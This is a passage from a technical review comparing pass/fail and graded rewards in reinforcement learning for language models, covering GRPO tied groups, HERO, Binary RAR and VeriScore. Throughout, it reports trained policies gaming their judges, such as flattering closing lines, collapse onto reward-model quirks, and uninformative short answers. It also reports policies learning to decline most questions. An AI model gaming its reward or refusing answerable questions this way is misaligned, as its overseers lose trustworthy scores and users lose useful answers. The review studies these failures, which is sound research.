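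GRPO loses still more because it learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same verdict. With a pass rate of $p$ and groups of eight, this happens with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. *Dynamic sampling*, a common remedy, keeps generating answers until at least one passes and one fails. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of answers this takes as $\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$.

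| Pass rate | Average information per verdict | Chance that all eight verdicts agree | Expected answers until both verdicts occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 92% | 100 |
| 5% | 0.29 bits | 66% | 20 |
| 20% | 0.72 bits | 17% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.8% | 3 |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 66% | 20 |

A graded score can keep a group of attempts useful for training even when they all fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training, points out that two wrong attempts can be wrong by different amounts, so a continuous reward still separates them on problems the policy can't yet solve.

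But a count of bits includes distinctions that don't mean anything. The eight scores in the all-good group from the opening example carry about 2.2 bits each, none of it about quality. The argument for fine grades is therefore stronger when every answer in a group fails, because some attempts probably did get further than others.

### Working around tied groups

Developers who want to keep pass/fail rewards usually discard the tied groups, in which every answer gets the same reward. *DAPO* (2025) made this standard practice. Its algorithm samples new prompts to replace the tied groups until the batch is full, and in the paper's experiments, training reached the same performance faster. Replacing tied groups becomes more necessary as the policy improves, because all eight answers are correct for more prompts.

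A chart of training steps overstates the saving because it leaves out the discarded answers. Training *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a model for school mathematics, required generating up to three to nine times as many samples per batch. Filtering doesn't always improve the results, either. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 70.6 with the filter and 71.2 without it.

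Filtering also changes what the policy trains on. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that it concentrates training on medium-difficulty problems, and instead draws more samples for the hard ones. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) claims that on hard prompts the filter teaches the policy more to avoid sampled wrong answers than to repeat right ones. At a 5% pass rate, a wrong answer has only a 30% chance of sharing its group with a right one, so keeping only mixed groups makes the average push against a wrong answer 3.3 times as strong, while the average push towards a right answer hardly changes. However, the advantages in every group sum to zero, so the total push against wrong answers equals the total push towards right ones, with or without the filter.

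Another approach is to choose prompts by difficulty before generating a full group. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a separate estimator to predict the pass rate and keeps prompts with intermediate values. This avoids spending compute on tied groups but depends on good predictions, and difficulty labels can be misleading. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that prompts labelled unlearnable still produced mixed groups on an average of 2.14 steps per run, against 3.13 for learnable ones. Each of the 156 prompts it followed produced a mixed group in at least one of five runs. Removing the prompts labelled unlearnable would have lost some usable signal, although the model improved slowly on many of them even when they provided it.

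A third remedy is to reuse earlier correct answers. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages, stops at the first correct answer and, if none appears, inserts an old correct answer to the same prompt. Reuse works only if the policy has solved the problem before. If it never has, a pass/fail reward gives it nothing to learn from, regardless of the sampling method.

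Keeping tied groups in training has some effect if there is a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a policy on 190 mathematics problems, each of which a small Qwen model had got either always right or always wrong in 512 attempts. The reward gave no direction, so the penalty dominated the updates and mainly kept the policy close to its starting point.

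### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

The tied group is an extreme case of a more general problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy learns slowly whenever the reward gives similar scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks those answers perfectly.

The reason lies in the policy gradient. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient is the covariance between the reward and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, the direction that makes an answer more likely. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

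$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]\big\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\cdot\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}$$

If the reward hardly varies, the objective is nearly flat and the policy hardly moves. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives vanish too, so the policy cannot quickly reach a region where the gradient is larger. By their first theorem, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over prompts. Reducing this variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the guaranteed minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to increases in the gold score as well as in the judge's score.

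The second theorem compares two reward models used to train a simplified policy that has a separate weight for every answer. The first ranks every pair of answers correctly but scores all likely answers almost the same, and training with it can take arbitrarily long. Training is fast with the second, which ranks nearly every pair wrongly but scores one good answer far above the rest. A third theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy, since the same reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's.

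To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, against several reward models. The gold score came from another reward model, ArmoRM. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth from the gold score by shrinking the gaps between answers' scores while keeping the answers in the same order. All rewards were on a common scale.

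| Reward used for training | Variance under the starting policy | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% |
| Gold score | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate reward with small gaps between scores raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the flawed reward models raised the gold score more than training on the gold score itself. After one pass, improvement in the gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. With longer training, the gold score levelled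 off earlier under the flawed reward models and sometimes fell.

This evidence is somewhat weakened by its gold score, which came from ArmoRM, one of the reward models that Viswanathan and colleagues found to be oversensitive. Some of the measured improvement may have been a better match to ArmoRM's quirks. The experiment also used RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would undo any shrinking that is uniform within a prompt.

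A reward can have high variance without fine grades. The highest possible variance for rewards between 0 and 1 is 0.25, and a pass/fail reward reaches it when half the answers pass. The theorem is therefore an argument for a well-placed pass/fail threshold over a fine score with small gaps. It is also an argument against a threshold that almost every answer fails, since the variance at a 1% pass rate is only about 0.01, and against the far end of a sigmoid, where scores barely differ.

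Viswanathan and colleagues reply that variance helps only when it comes from answers of different quality. A second experiment by Razin and colleagues supports this claim. Of four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the gold score did not rise to match.

### Fine grades inside a pass/fail check

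If variance should come from real differences, one solution is to let a reliable check settle the large differences and use a reward model only for the small ones. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, do this for mathematics with a method called HERO. A *verifier*, here a program that compares the final answer with the known solution, passes or fails each answer in the group. HERO then rescales the reward model's scores separately among the passes and the fails:

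$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the answer fails} \\ 1-\beta+2\beta u & \text{if it passes} \end{cases} \qquad u = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}+\varepsilon}$$

The minimum and maximum come from the answer's own class, so $u$ runs from 0 for the lowest score in the class to 1 for the highest. With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, failed answers get between −0.05 and 0.05 and passed answers get between 0.95 and 1.05, so a failed answer always ranks below a passed one, whatever score the reward model gives it.

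HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely:

$$w = w_{\min} + (w_{\max}-w_{\min})\,\sigma\big(k(s_x-\bar s)\big)$$

Here $s_x$ is the standard deviation of the scores on the prompt and $\bar s$ is its running average. The main text gives a range of 0.5 to 2 for the weight, and the appendix gives 0.4 to 3. The formula for the final reward, $w\hat r$, multiplies all rewards on a prompt by the same number, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. The weight can therefore matter only if the code applies it to the advantages or omits the division. In an ablation, the weighting raised the average on easily checked tests from 60.8 to 62.0 and the score on a harder set of 250 problems from 69.4 to 73.2, a gain of about ten problems.

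Tao and colleagues trained two models on problems that were easy for the verifier to check, problems that were hard to check, or an equal mixture of both. The table gives average accuracy on four easy-to-check benchmarks and on two hard-to-check ones, which GPT-4-class models graded against reference answers. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model scored 48.2 on the easy-to-check benchmarks and 47.1 on the hard-to-check ones, and the OctoThinker model scored 33.3 and 27.0.

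| Model and training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B, easy to check | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, hard to check | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
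| OctoThinker-8B, mixed | 35.6 / 30.1 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

HERO has the best average in all twelve comparisons, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The exact margins are less certain, because Tao and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs. Also, the Qwen model trained with only the reward model has identical scores on the four easy benchmarks for hard and mixed training problems, which looks like a copying error.

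Simply adding the two rewards worked much less well. Across three weightings, the sum scored at most 58.7 on the easy tests and 61.4 on the 250 harder problems, about the same as the verifier alone (58.3 and 61.0). Using a reward model ten times as large within HERO made little difference.

Fine grades may not explain all of the gain. The verifier often rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. On a set of difficult cases, two versions of it recognized only 38.6% and 68.4% of the correct answers. HERO can score such answers above other rejected ones, but a better pass/fail judge could also give them credit. Tao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a pass/fail judge. For the model trained on easily checked problems, this raised the average on the hard tests from 57.1 to 62.5, more than half of the way to HERO's 66.3. With mixed training problems, the model trained with this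 judge scored 63.3, against 64.1 with HERO. On the easy tests, though, HERO kept a clear lead after training on easily checked problems (62.0 to 58.1).

### Exploiting the reward model among passing answers

The reward model in these experiments is certainly exploitable. When Tao and colleagues trained on it alone with hard-to-check problems, its average score rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard benchmark, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and to almost zero by step 150. (The comparison above credits the same condition with 79.6% on this benchmark, so it presumably uses a checkpoint from before the collapse.)

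HERO prevents this kind of collapse as long as some answers in the group pass, because a wrong answer can't score higher than a passing one. It offers much less protection against tricks that leave the final answer correct. Suppose the verifier passes the five good answers in the opening example, including the one with the flattering last line. With $\beta = 0.05$, the flattering answer gets an advantage of +0.89 and the answer that scored 8.1 gets +0.68. With raw scores, they got +0.90 and +0.67, so HERO only slightly reduces the flattering answer's lead.

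HERO stretches the scores in each class to fill the whole permitted range. So if only two answers pass, the higher-scoring one gets the same extra reward whether it leads by 0.01 or 10 points on the reward model's scale.

In the all-good group, the narrow range gives no protection. Every answer passes, so HERO only shifts and rescales the reward model's scores, and GRPO's division cancels the rescaling. The flattering answer gets +2.12, the same as with raw scores. HERO is meant to provide a training signal in groups where pass/fail rewards give none, but in those groups the signal depends entirely on the reward model. The Qwen runs also had no KL penalty to limit how far the policy could drift.

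Tao and colleagues did not measure whether policies exploited this, but they checked how well the reward model separates answers that the verifier passes from those it fails. In a random pair of one passing and one failing answer from the same group, the reward model scores the passing answer higher 79% of the time on average, and 92% of the time in the median group. This test doesn't measure how the reward model ranks passing answers against each other, which is where the exploitable differences lie. The benchmarks don't measure it either, because they grade only the final answer. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that policies may still exploit the reward model's remaining biases.

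One HERO ablation suggests a safer version that gives every passing answer the same reward and grades only the failures, so correct answers gain nothing from flattery. Scores rose from 59.4 to 61.4 on the easy tests, which is most of full HERO's gain there, and from 62.2 to 68.4 on the hard ones.

### When partial credit holds the policy back

Grading failures has its own risk, even if the grades are accurate. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Razin's paper from the same Princeton group, proves that a policy can get stuck on mediocre answers because they earn a decent reward and are easy to find.

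In a simple model, each answer has its own weight, which grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). Suppose the best answer gets a reward of 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer gets 0.8 and has a probability of 30%, and all others get −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the best answer's weight grows at a rate of $0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.014$ and the mediocre one's at $0.30 \times 1.24 = 0.37$, about 26 times as fast. The mediocre answer soon takes nearly all the probability, and once the policy almost always gives the same answer, the gradient nearly vanishes. If the mediocre answer got −1 like the rest, only the best answer would gain weight.

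Shang and colleagues prove that partial credit for a mediocre answer can delay learning the best one for arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. This argument for pass/fail rewards doesn't depend on judge error, but it assumes exact gradients, in which a rare success always counts. With groups of eight sampled answers and a 1% pass rate, all eight fail 92% of the time, and a pass/fail reward then gives no signal. The delay also depends on how similar the answers are. If learning the mediocre answer makes the best one more likely too, as half a proof might lead to a whole one, partial credit need not cause a delay.

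Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the answer with a verb. A partial-credit reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and a pass/fail reward gave one point only for following both, which was the true goal. When one instruction was much easier for the starting model, partial credit could teach it only that one, while the pass/fail reward taught both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. There were exceptions in which partial credit taught both instructions quickly and the pass/fail reward failed.

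A better-designed reward can partly fix this. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) rewards each new intermediate result on the way to a solution. Its analysis shows that training on these rewards directly can favour policies that aren't the best at solving the whole problem. The method therefore gives full credit for earlier results once the policy reaches a later one that makes them unnecessary. The best policies under the graded reward are then also the best under the pass/fail one, though training won't necessarily find them quickly.

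Partial credit also has to measure real progress. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model using either exact match with the correct answer or F1, which measures word overlap with that answer, as the reward. Both versions were tested by exact match on held-out questions. The averages were almost the same, at 48.2 for F1 and 48.0 for exact match. F1 helped with factual questions, raising accuracy from 21.1% to 22.9% on one set and from 40.4% to 41.6% on another. It did worse on arithmetic and finance, where an answer with one wrong digit may share most of its words with the right one.

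An extra grade can also require more precision than the judge has. *R3S* (2026) trained a model to translate mathematics problems and judged each translation by whether a solver could get the right answer from it. The pass/fail reward required at least one correct solution. A three-grade version gave only half credit if the solver's success rate fell well below its rate on the English original. On a multilingual mathematics benchmark, the model trained with three grades scored 46.8%, compared with 47.4% for pass/fail. The middle grade depends on a success rate estimated from a few attempts, whereas one correct solution is enough to show that a translation is usable.

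## Comparisons of coarse and fine rewards

Several research groups have trained the same model on a coarse reward and on a fine one. The coarse reward gave better results in some comparisons and the fine one in others. In most of them, the two training runs also differed in other ways, such as what the judge looked for or how long training lasted.

### A binary reward for factual accuracy

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, report one of the clearest successes of a coarse reward. They wanted to reduce *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact, without making its answers less useful. Their *binary retrieval-augmented reward* (Binary RAR) is 1 if nothing in an answer contradicts a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

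For each training prompt, the researchers collected up to ten web pages in advance. During training, a search program picks the eight passages that best match the answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against them for contradictions. Omissions and claims that the passages don't mention don't count as errors, so answering "I don't know" earns a 1.

They compared this reward with two finer ones. The first, *VeriScore*, splits an answer into factual claims, checks each against retrieved passages and calculates the share that the passages support. The second was a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on questions from real users, using GRPO with groups of eight answers.

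| Model and reward | Incorrect claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Quality rating, 0–10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7% |
| Quality rating, 0–10 | 68.1% | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4% |
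| Binary RAR | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0% |

We can learn little about coarseness from the quality rating, because its prompt was about quality in general. When the researchers corrected a factual error in one example answer, its rating rose by only 0.1.

Binary RAR and VeriScore reduced the 8B model's errors in long answers by similar amounts, but VeriScore lowered its AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points and Binary RAR lowered it by less than one. VeriScore also lowered the average over ten general benchmarks from 61.6 to 59.6. More than 80% of that drop came from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions, the VeriScore policy did better than the Binary RAR policy (88.7 to 85.2).

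Binary RAR also made biographies much shorter. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, most of the improvement came from declining to answer. After training, the 8B model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions. The share of wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the reported figures imply that the share of correct answers also fell, from about 20% to 18%. A model that declined every question would give no wrong answers, so the share of wrong answers needs to be paired with a test of whether the model can still answer correctly. When the researchers told the model to guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training.

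### Other differences between the two rewards

Binary RAR and VeriScore differ in what they check as well as in the number of possible values. VeriScore checks whether the documents support a claim, while Binary RAR checks whether they contradict it. An obscure but true claim that appears in none of the documents therefore lowers the VeriScore reward but leaves Binary RAR unchanged.

VeriScore and Binary RAR also score "I don't know" differently. Under the usual VeriScore formula, given in *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), it scores 0 because it contains no supported claims. Binary RAR gives it full marks. Part of the gap on short questions therefore comes from rewarding abstention, which a graded reward could also do.

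A third reward level would help here. If the policy has a probability $c$ of being right, answering earns an average Binary RAR reward of about $c$, and declining earns 1. Declining is never worse, so only the KL penalty keeps the policy answering. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, describe a method called KnowRL that gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then earns $2c-(1-c)$ on average, which beats declining if $c$ is above two-thirds. But when they reproduced KnowRL, it still collapsed into refusals if they used the released learning rate or skipped the supervised stage before reinforcement learning.

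Judging the whole answer also creates a pressure towards brevity that has nothing to do with having two values. Suppose that an answer makes $n$ claims and each is true with probability $q$, independently of the others. The expected rewards are roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{whole}}] = q^n, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{share}}] = q$$

If each claim is independently correct with probability $q = 0.95$, an answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time and one with five claims passes 77% of the time. The expected share of correct claims is 95% either way. Removing any uncertain claim raises the expected pass/fail reward, but it raises the expected share only if that claim is less certain than the average of the others. A fine-grained reward equal to $q^n$, where $n$ is the number of claims, would create exactly the same pressure to remove claims as the pass/fail reward.

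Chen and colleagues also trained the VeriScore policies for 1,000 steps, compared with about 2,000 for the others. Their rule was to stop a run once a checkpoint had lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, but the 8B VeriScore policy in the table had lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score. An earlier checkpoint would probably have been more useful but made more false claims.

The measure of errors in long answers favoured VeriScore, because the researchers used the same prompts for extracting and checking claims as in VeriScore training, though with different models. Binary RAR still did better on this measure.

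### Separating coarseness from the rest

Chen and colleagues ran further versions of the rewards that separate some of these causes. Four of the rewards form a grid:

| What the verifier judges | Graded reward | Pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| Separate claims | VeriScore: answers became less useful | VeriScore cut at 0.5: answers still became less useful |
| The whole answer | Rating from 0 to 10: the policy exploited the verifier's taste in style | Binary RAR: usefulness held up |

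Coarseness alone can't explain the result, because VeriScore was still sensitive to style when reduced to pass/fail. Judging the whole answer wasn't enough either, since the 0–10 rating from the same verifier also failed. Another version of the reward measured the share of claims that the documents don't contradict, which removes the difference between checking for support and checking for contradiction. With this reward, the policy produced correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

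Neither row of the grid fully isolates the effect of coarseness. A VeriScore cut at 0.5 passes an answer even if half of its claims lack support, while Binary RAR fails an answer for one contradiction. A cut that required every claim to be supported would have been closer to Binary RAR.

The two prompts for judging whole answers differ too. The pass/fail prompt instructs the verifier to give a 0 only if there is a clear contradiction. The 0–10 prompt instructs it to rate its confidence that there is no error, and to give 8, 9 or 10 to any answer it is very confident is accurate, without defining the difference between those grades. If all eight answers in a group are accurate, GRPO therefore magnifies differences that may depend mostly on how assured each answer sounds. This supports merging grades that have no separate meaning, but it is weaker evidence against ratings whose grades do have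 separate meanings. Converting the same ratings to pass/fail with a cutoff of 5 would have shown how much of the problem came from the grades.

The policy could also exploit Binary RAR. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, it learned to give very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contradict anything, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. The researchers don't name the model when they discuss this result, but it was probably the 4B one, since they used 0.003 for that model in the main experiment, while the 8B model did well with 0.001. A coefficient that is safe for one model may therefore be too low for another in the same family.

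The later conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* argues theoretically that Binary RAR makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. This agrees with the earlier result that the best policy under a binary reward keeps the relative odds of passing answers. But the overall odds of short versus long answers still change, because short ones pass more often. If 10% of answers are short and 90% of those pass, while only 30% of long ones do, short answers make up a quarter of all passing answers. A policy that wrote only passing answers, with their relative odds unchanged, would therefore write short ones two and a half times as often as before training.

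This calculation doesn't explain the difference between the two KL coefficients. The factor $e^{1/b}$ that favours passing answers is about $e^{333}$ at $b = 0.003$ and $e^{1000}$ at $b = 0.001$, so failing answers would practically vanish in both cases, leaving the same ideal policy. The collapse into short answers must therefore come from how training proceeds, for example because it reinforces the easiest passing answers first. A lay summary of the conference version says that models can't cheat by giving shorter answers, but they did so at the lower coefficient.

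### Other tests of the same two rewards

Luo and colleagues trained four models with Binary RAR and with a VeriScore reward as baselines for their own method. They scored the trained models on five sets of factual prompts with VeriScore's F1, which combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, counted up to a target. For each model, the average scores under the two rewards differed by at most 0.7 points, with Binary RAR higher for two models and lower for the other two. Across the 20 pairings of model and prompt set, Binary RAR scored higher in 11.

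This looks like a tie, though the measure favours the VeriScore policies, and the VeriScore reward in these runs also included terms for detail and relevance. Both rewards achieved little on the Qwen models that both groups used, which is harder to reconcile with the original result. If Binary RAR had halved the number of claims in biographies while keeping nearly all the correct ones, F1 should have risen clearly, but for Qwen3-8B it went from 39.90 to 40.05. Luo and colleagues didn't compare the two policies' usefulness on a benchmark such as AlpacaEval, so the largest advantage that Chen and colleagues found for Binary RAR still lacks an independent check.

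VeriScore is also an imperfect gold score. Amatya and colleagues point out that it credits any supported claim, even one irrelevant to the question. They reproduced FactGRPO, a method that trains on claim counts, and found irrelevant claims in 36% of the resulting biographies. Across the methods that wrote long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points.

Part of FactGRPO's reward is $S/(1+T)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. If 80% of claims are supported, an answer with four claims earns 0.64 and one with twenty earns 0.76, so this formula rewards longer answers, whereas the plain share $S/T$ would not. However, the run used only a tenth of the published amount of training, so it can't show what the full method would do.

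### Binary and soft verdicts from one verifier

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) come much closer to changing only the form of the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on exam questions with written reference answers. A verifier reads the last step of a solution and outputs 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The binary reward is this output, and the soft reward is the probability the verifier assigns to 1.

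They used two verifiers, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 7B model trained to imitate its verdicts. The table shows accuracy on 6,000 college-level questions from many subjects. The policy scored 15.0% on these questions before training. REINFORCE++ is a variant of REINFORCE.

| Algorithm | 72B verifier: binary / soft | 7B verifier: binary / soft |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 26.6% / 30.3% | 27.3% / 31.2% |
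| RLOO | 28.4% / 30.6% | 28.1% / 30.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 30.3% / 28.8% | 29.1% / 29.0% |

The soft reward performed clearly better than the binary reward with REINFORCE and RLOO, and slightly worse with REINFORCE++. On mathematics questions, no difference exceeded 0.8 points. Su and colleagues suggest that the verifier is nearly certain about most mathematics answers, which would make the soft reward almost binary.

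Fine rewards did better in these results, but that may not mean the extra grades carry extra information. The paper defines the binary verdict as a random sample from the verifier's probabilities, so the two rewards have the same objective and differ only in that the binary one is noisier, as with the sampled verdicts discussed earlier.

The noise matters because the algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation before applying the KL penalty. Suppose half the answers have a 90% chance of passing and the other half have a 20% chance. The soft rewards have a standard deviation of 0.35, so after division the two groups are $0.7/0.35 = 2$ units apart. Sampling pass/fail verdicts from these probabilities raises the standard deviation to 0.50 and shrinks the average gap to 1.4 units. The soft reward therefore pushes the policy about 40% harder against the same penalty. A weaker KL penalty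 or several verdicts per answer might give the binary reward much of the same benefit.

Noise reduction also doesn't explain why the soft reward lost 1.5 points with REINFORCE++ and the 72B verifier. The researchers report only one result per condition, so training runs may vary by this much. Their gold score isn't independent of the training reward, since Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the test answers. Its grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's, but a policy that had learned to exploit its grading errors in training could still score higher on the test.

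In the same study, fine rewards from simple rules did worse than binary ones in all six comparisons, by 3.6 to 15.5 points. The binary rule checked whether the reference answer appeared in the policy's answer, and the fine rule measured the overlap between their words. Word overlap gives a correct answer a lower score if it includes an explanation, so this result is mostly evidence against word overlap as a measure.

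### Tasks with reliable partial credit

The largest gain from a fine reward is on a task with exact grades. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a formal verifier breaks a program's correctness into separate statements and tries to prove each one. The graded reward depends on how many it can prove, while the binary reward requires a complete and sound proof. Training with either reward used the same environment, settings, number of steps and number of graded attempts.

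Training with the binary reward worked nearly as well as training with the graded reward for repairing the annotations that guide a proof (75.2% against 76.7%), but much worse for writing code (71.0% against 93.5%). The paper attributes the gap in code writing to groups in which every attempt fails, because only the graded reward gives a signal there.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar comparison on images, where a model must draw a box around an object. The fine reward is the overlap between the drawn box and the correct one, and the binary rewards require an overlap above 0.5 or 0.75. When the test required an overlap of 0.5, every version succeeded about 78% of the time. On tests stricter than its own training threshold, each binary version did worse than the fine version. The algorithm also differed between the binary and fine versions, but the pattern is what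 one would expect when improving a box that already passes earns no extra reward.

In both tasks the reward measures the goal directly, so there is no judge bias to exploit. With a less direct measure, giving failed attempts different scores can do harm. *Physics-R1* (2026) compared a binary reward for correct physics answers with a five-part reward at the same training step, and the binary reward did better. In groups where every answer was wrong, the extra parts gave higher scores to answers with the right mathematical formatting, which a policy can produce without solving the problem.

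Partial credit from a fallible judge can still help, as HERO's results suggested. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained agents to fix software and added rankings of their behaviour to a pass/fail check. The table shows the average success rate and the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in three tries.

| Reward | Average success | Solved in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail only | 31.0% | 45.0% |
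| Rankings among passes | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Rankings among failures | 33.2% | 46.6% |
| Rankings among both | 33.1% | 44.6% |

Ranking the failures produced all of the average gain, and also ranking the passes added nothing. This matches HERO's ablation and is another reason to leave passing answers tied.

A binary reward can also do worse than a graded one because almost no answers pass. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 answers passed, and an answer with 92% of the available marks got zero. Under the graded versions, about 62% of answers earned some reward. A lower pass mark would have removed much of that difference while keeping the reward binary.

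### A cleaner test

A clean test would use one judge with one prompt to give each answer a fine-grained score, and vary only how that score becomes a reward. Researchers could use the score as it is, cap it, sort it into a few grades, or convert it to pass/fail at several different thresholds. If the judge samples its verdicts, they should use its probability of a pass as the fine score, so that coarse rewards come from applying thresholds to that probability rather than from sampled verdicts.

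A very small change can turn a fine reward into a coarse one. In *FARCA*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a verifier that gives each fact a score $h$ between 0 and 1, which they convert to $2h-1$. Using +1 for scores above 0.5 and −1 for the rest would make the reward coarse without changing the verifier or its evidence. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) held the policy, optimizer, settings and random seeds fixed in its comparisons. However, its fine rewards added a second model's judgement to the original reward, so the policy received new information as well as a reward with more levels.

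The gold score should come from people or exact checks, and cover qualities the judge might neglect. A test of factual accuracy needs a separate measure of usefulness, because otherwise short, evasive answers look like progress. Each condition also needs several training runs, since a single failed run can dominate an average, as it did for one of Viswanathan and colleagues' reward models.

Researchers should compare these gold scores at equal training time and again at equal KL distance from the starting policy. Suppose a fine reward reaches a gold score of 60 after 1,000 steps and a coarse one needs 2,000. If both policies are then equally far from the starting policy, the fine reward is faster but gives no more quality for the same amount of change. If the coarse policy instead scores 65 at that distance, it has gained more quality from the same amount of change, even though a comparison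 after 1,000 steps might have favoured the fine reward. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared policies at equal distance when they tested the log-sigmoid, but Chen and colleagues and Su and colleagues did not. Each condition is also worth running with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of squashing.

To test whether small differences in fine scores reflect information or error, researchers could also shuffle the fine scores within each group among answers that share a coarse grade. The shuffled reward has the same range and spread as the original, but its small differences no longer depend on the answers. If the original reward produces a higher gold score, its small differences contained useful information. If the shuffled reward does better, the policy was probably learning the judge's biases from the original. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*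 includes a related control that replaces the rankings with random rewards of the same size. Average success with random rewards was 30.9%, about the same as with pass/fail alone, so the gain to 33.2% with the actual rankings probably came from what they measured.

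## What policies exploit in a judge

An exploit can slightly raise the score of a good answer, as the flattering last line did in the opening example, or it can earn a high score for a worthless answer, such as a wrong solution that the judge marks as right. Merging nearby scores removes the reward for the flattering line but not for the wrong solution, because the judge already gives it the same grade as correct ones.

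The case for coarse grades therefore depends partly on which kind of exploit policies find in practice. Policies picked up small stylistic advantages in Viswanathan and colleagues' hedging experiment and in Chen and colleagues' test of a 0–10 rating. In several newer experiments on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer, policies mostly learned to write answers that the judge should have failed.

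### Worthless answers that pass

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems with whole-number answers. The only reward was a pass/fail verdict from a language model that compared the policy's answer with the correct one. A program hidden from the policy checked the same answers and provided the gold score.

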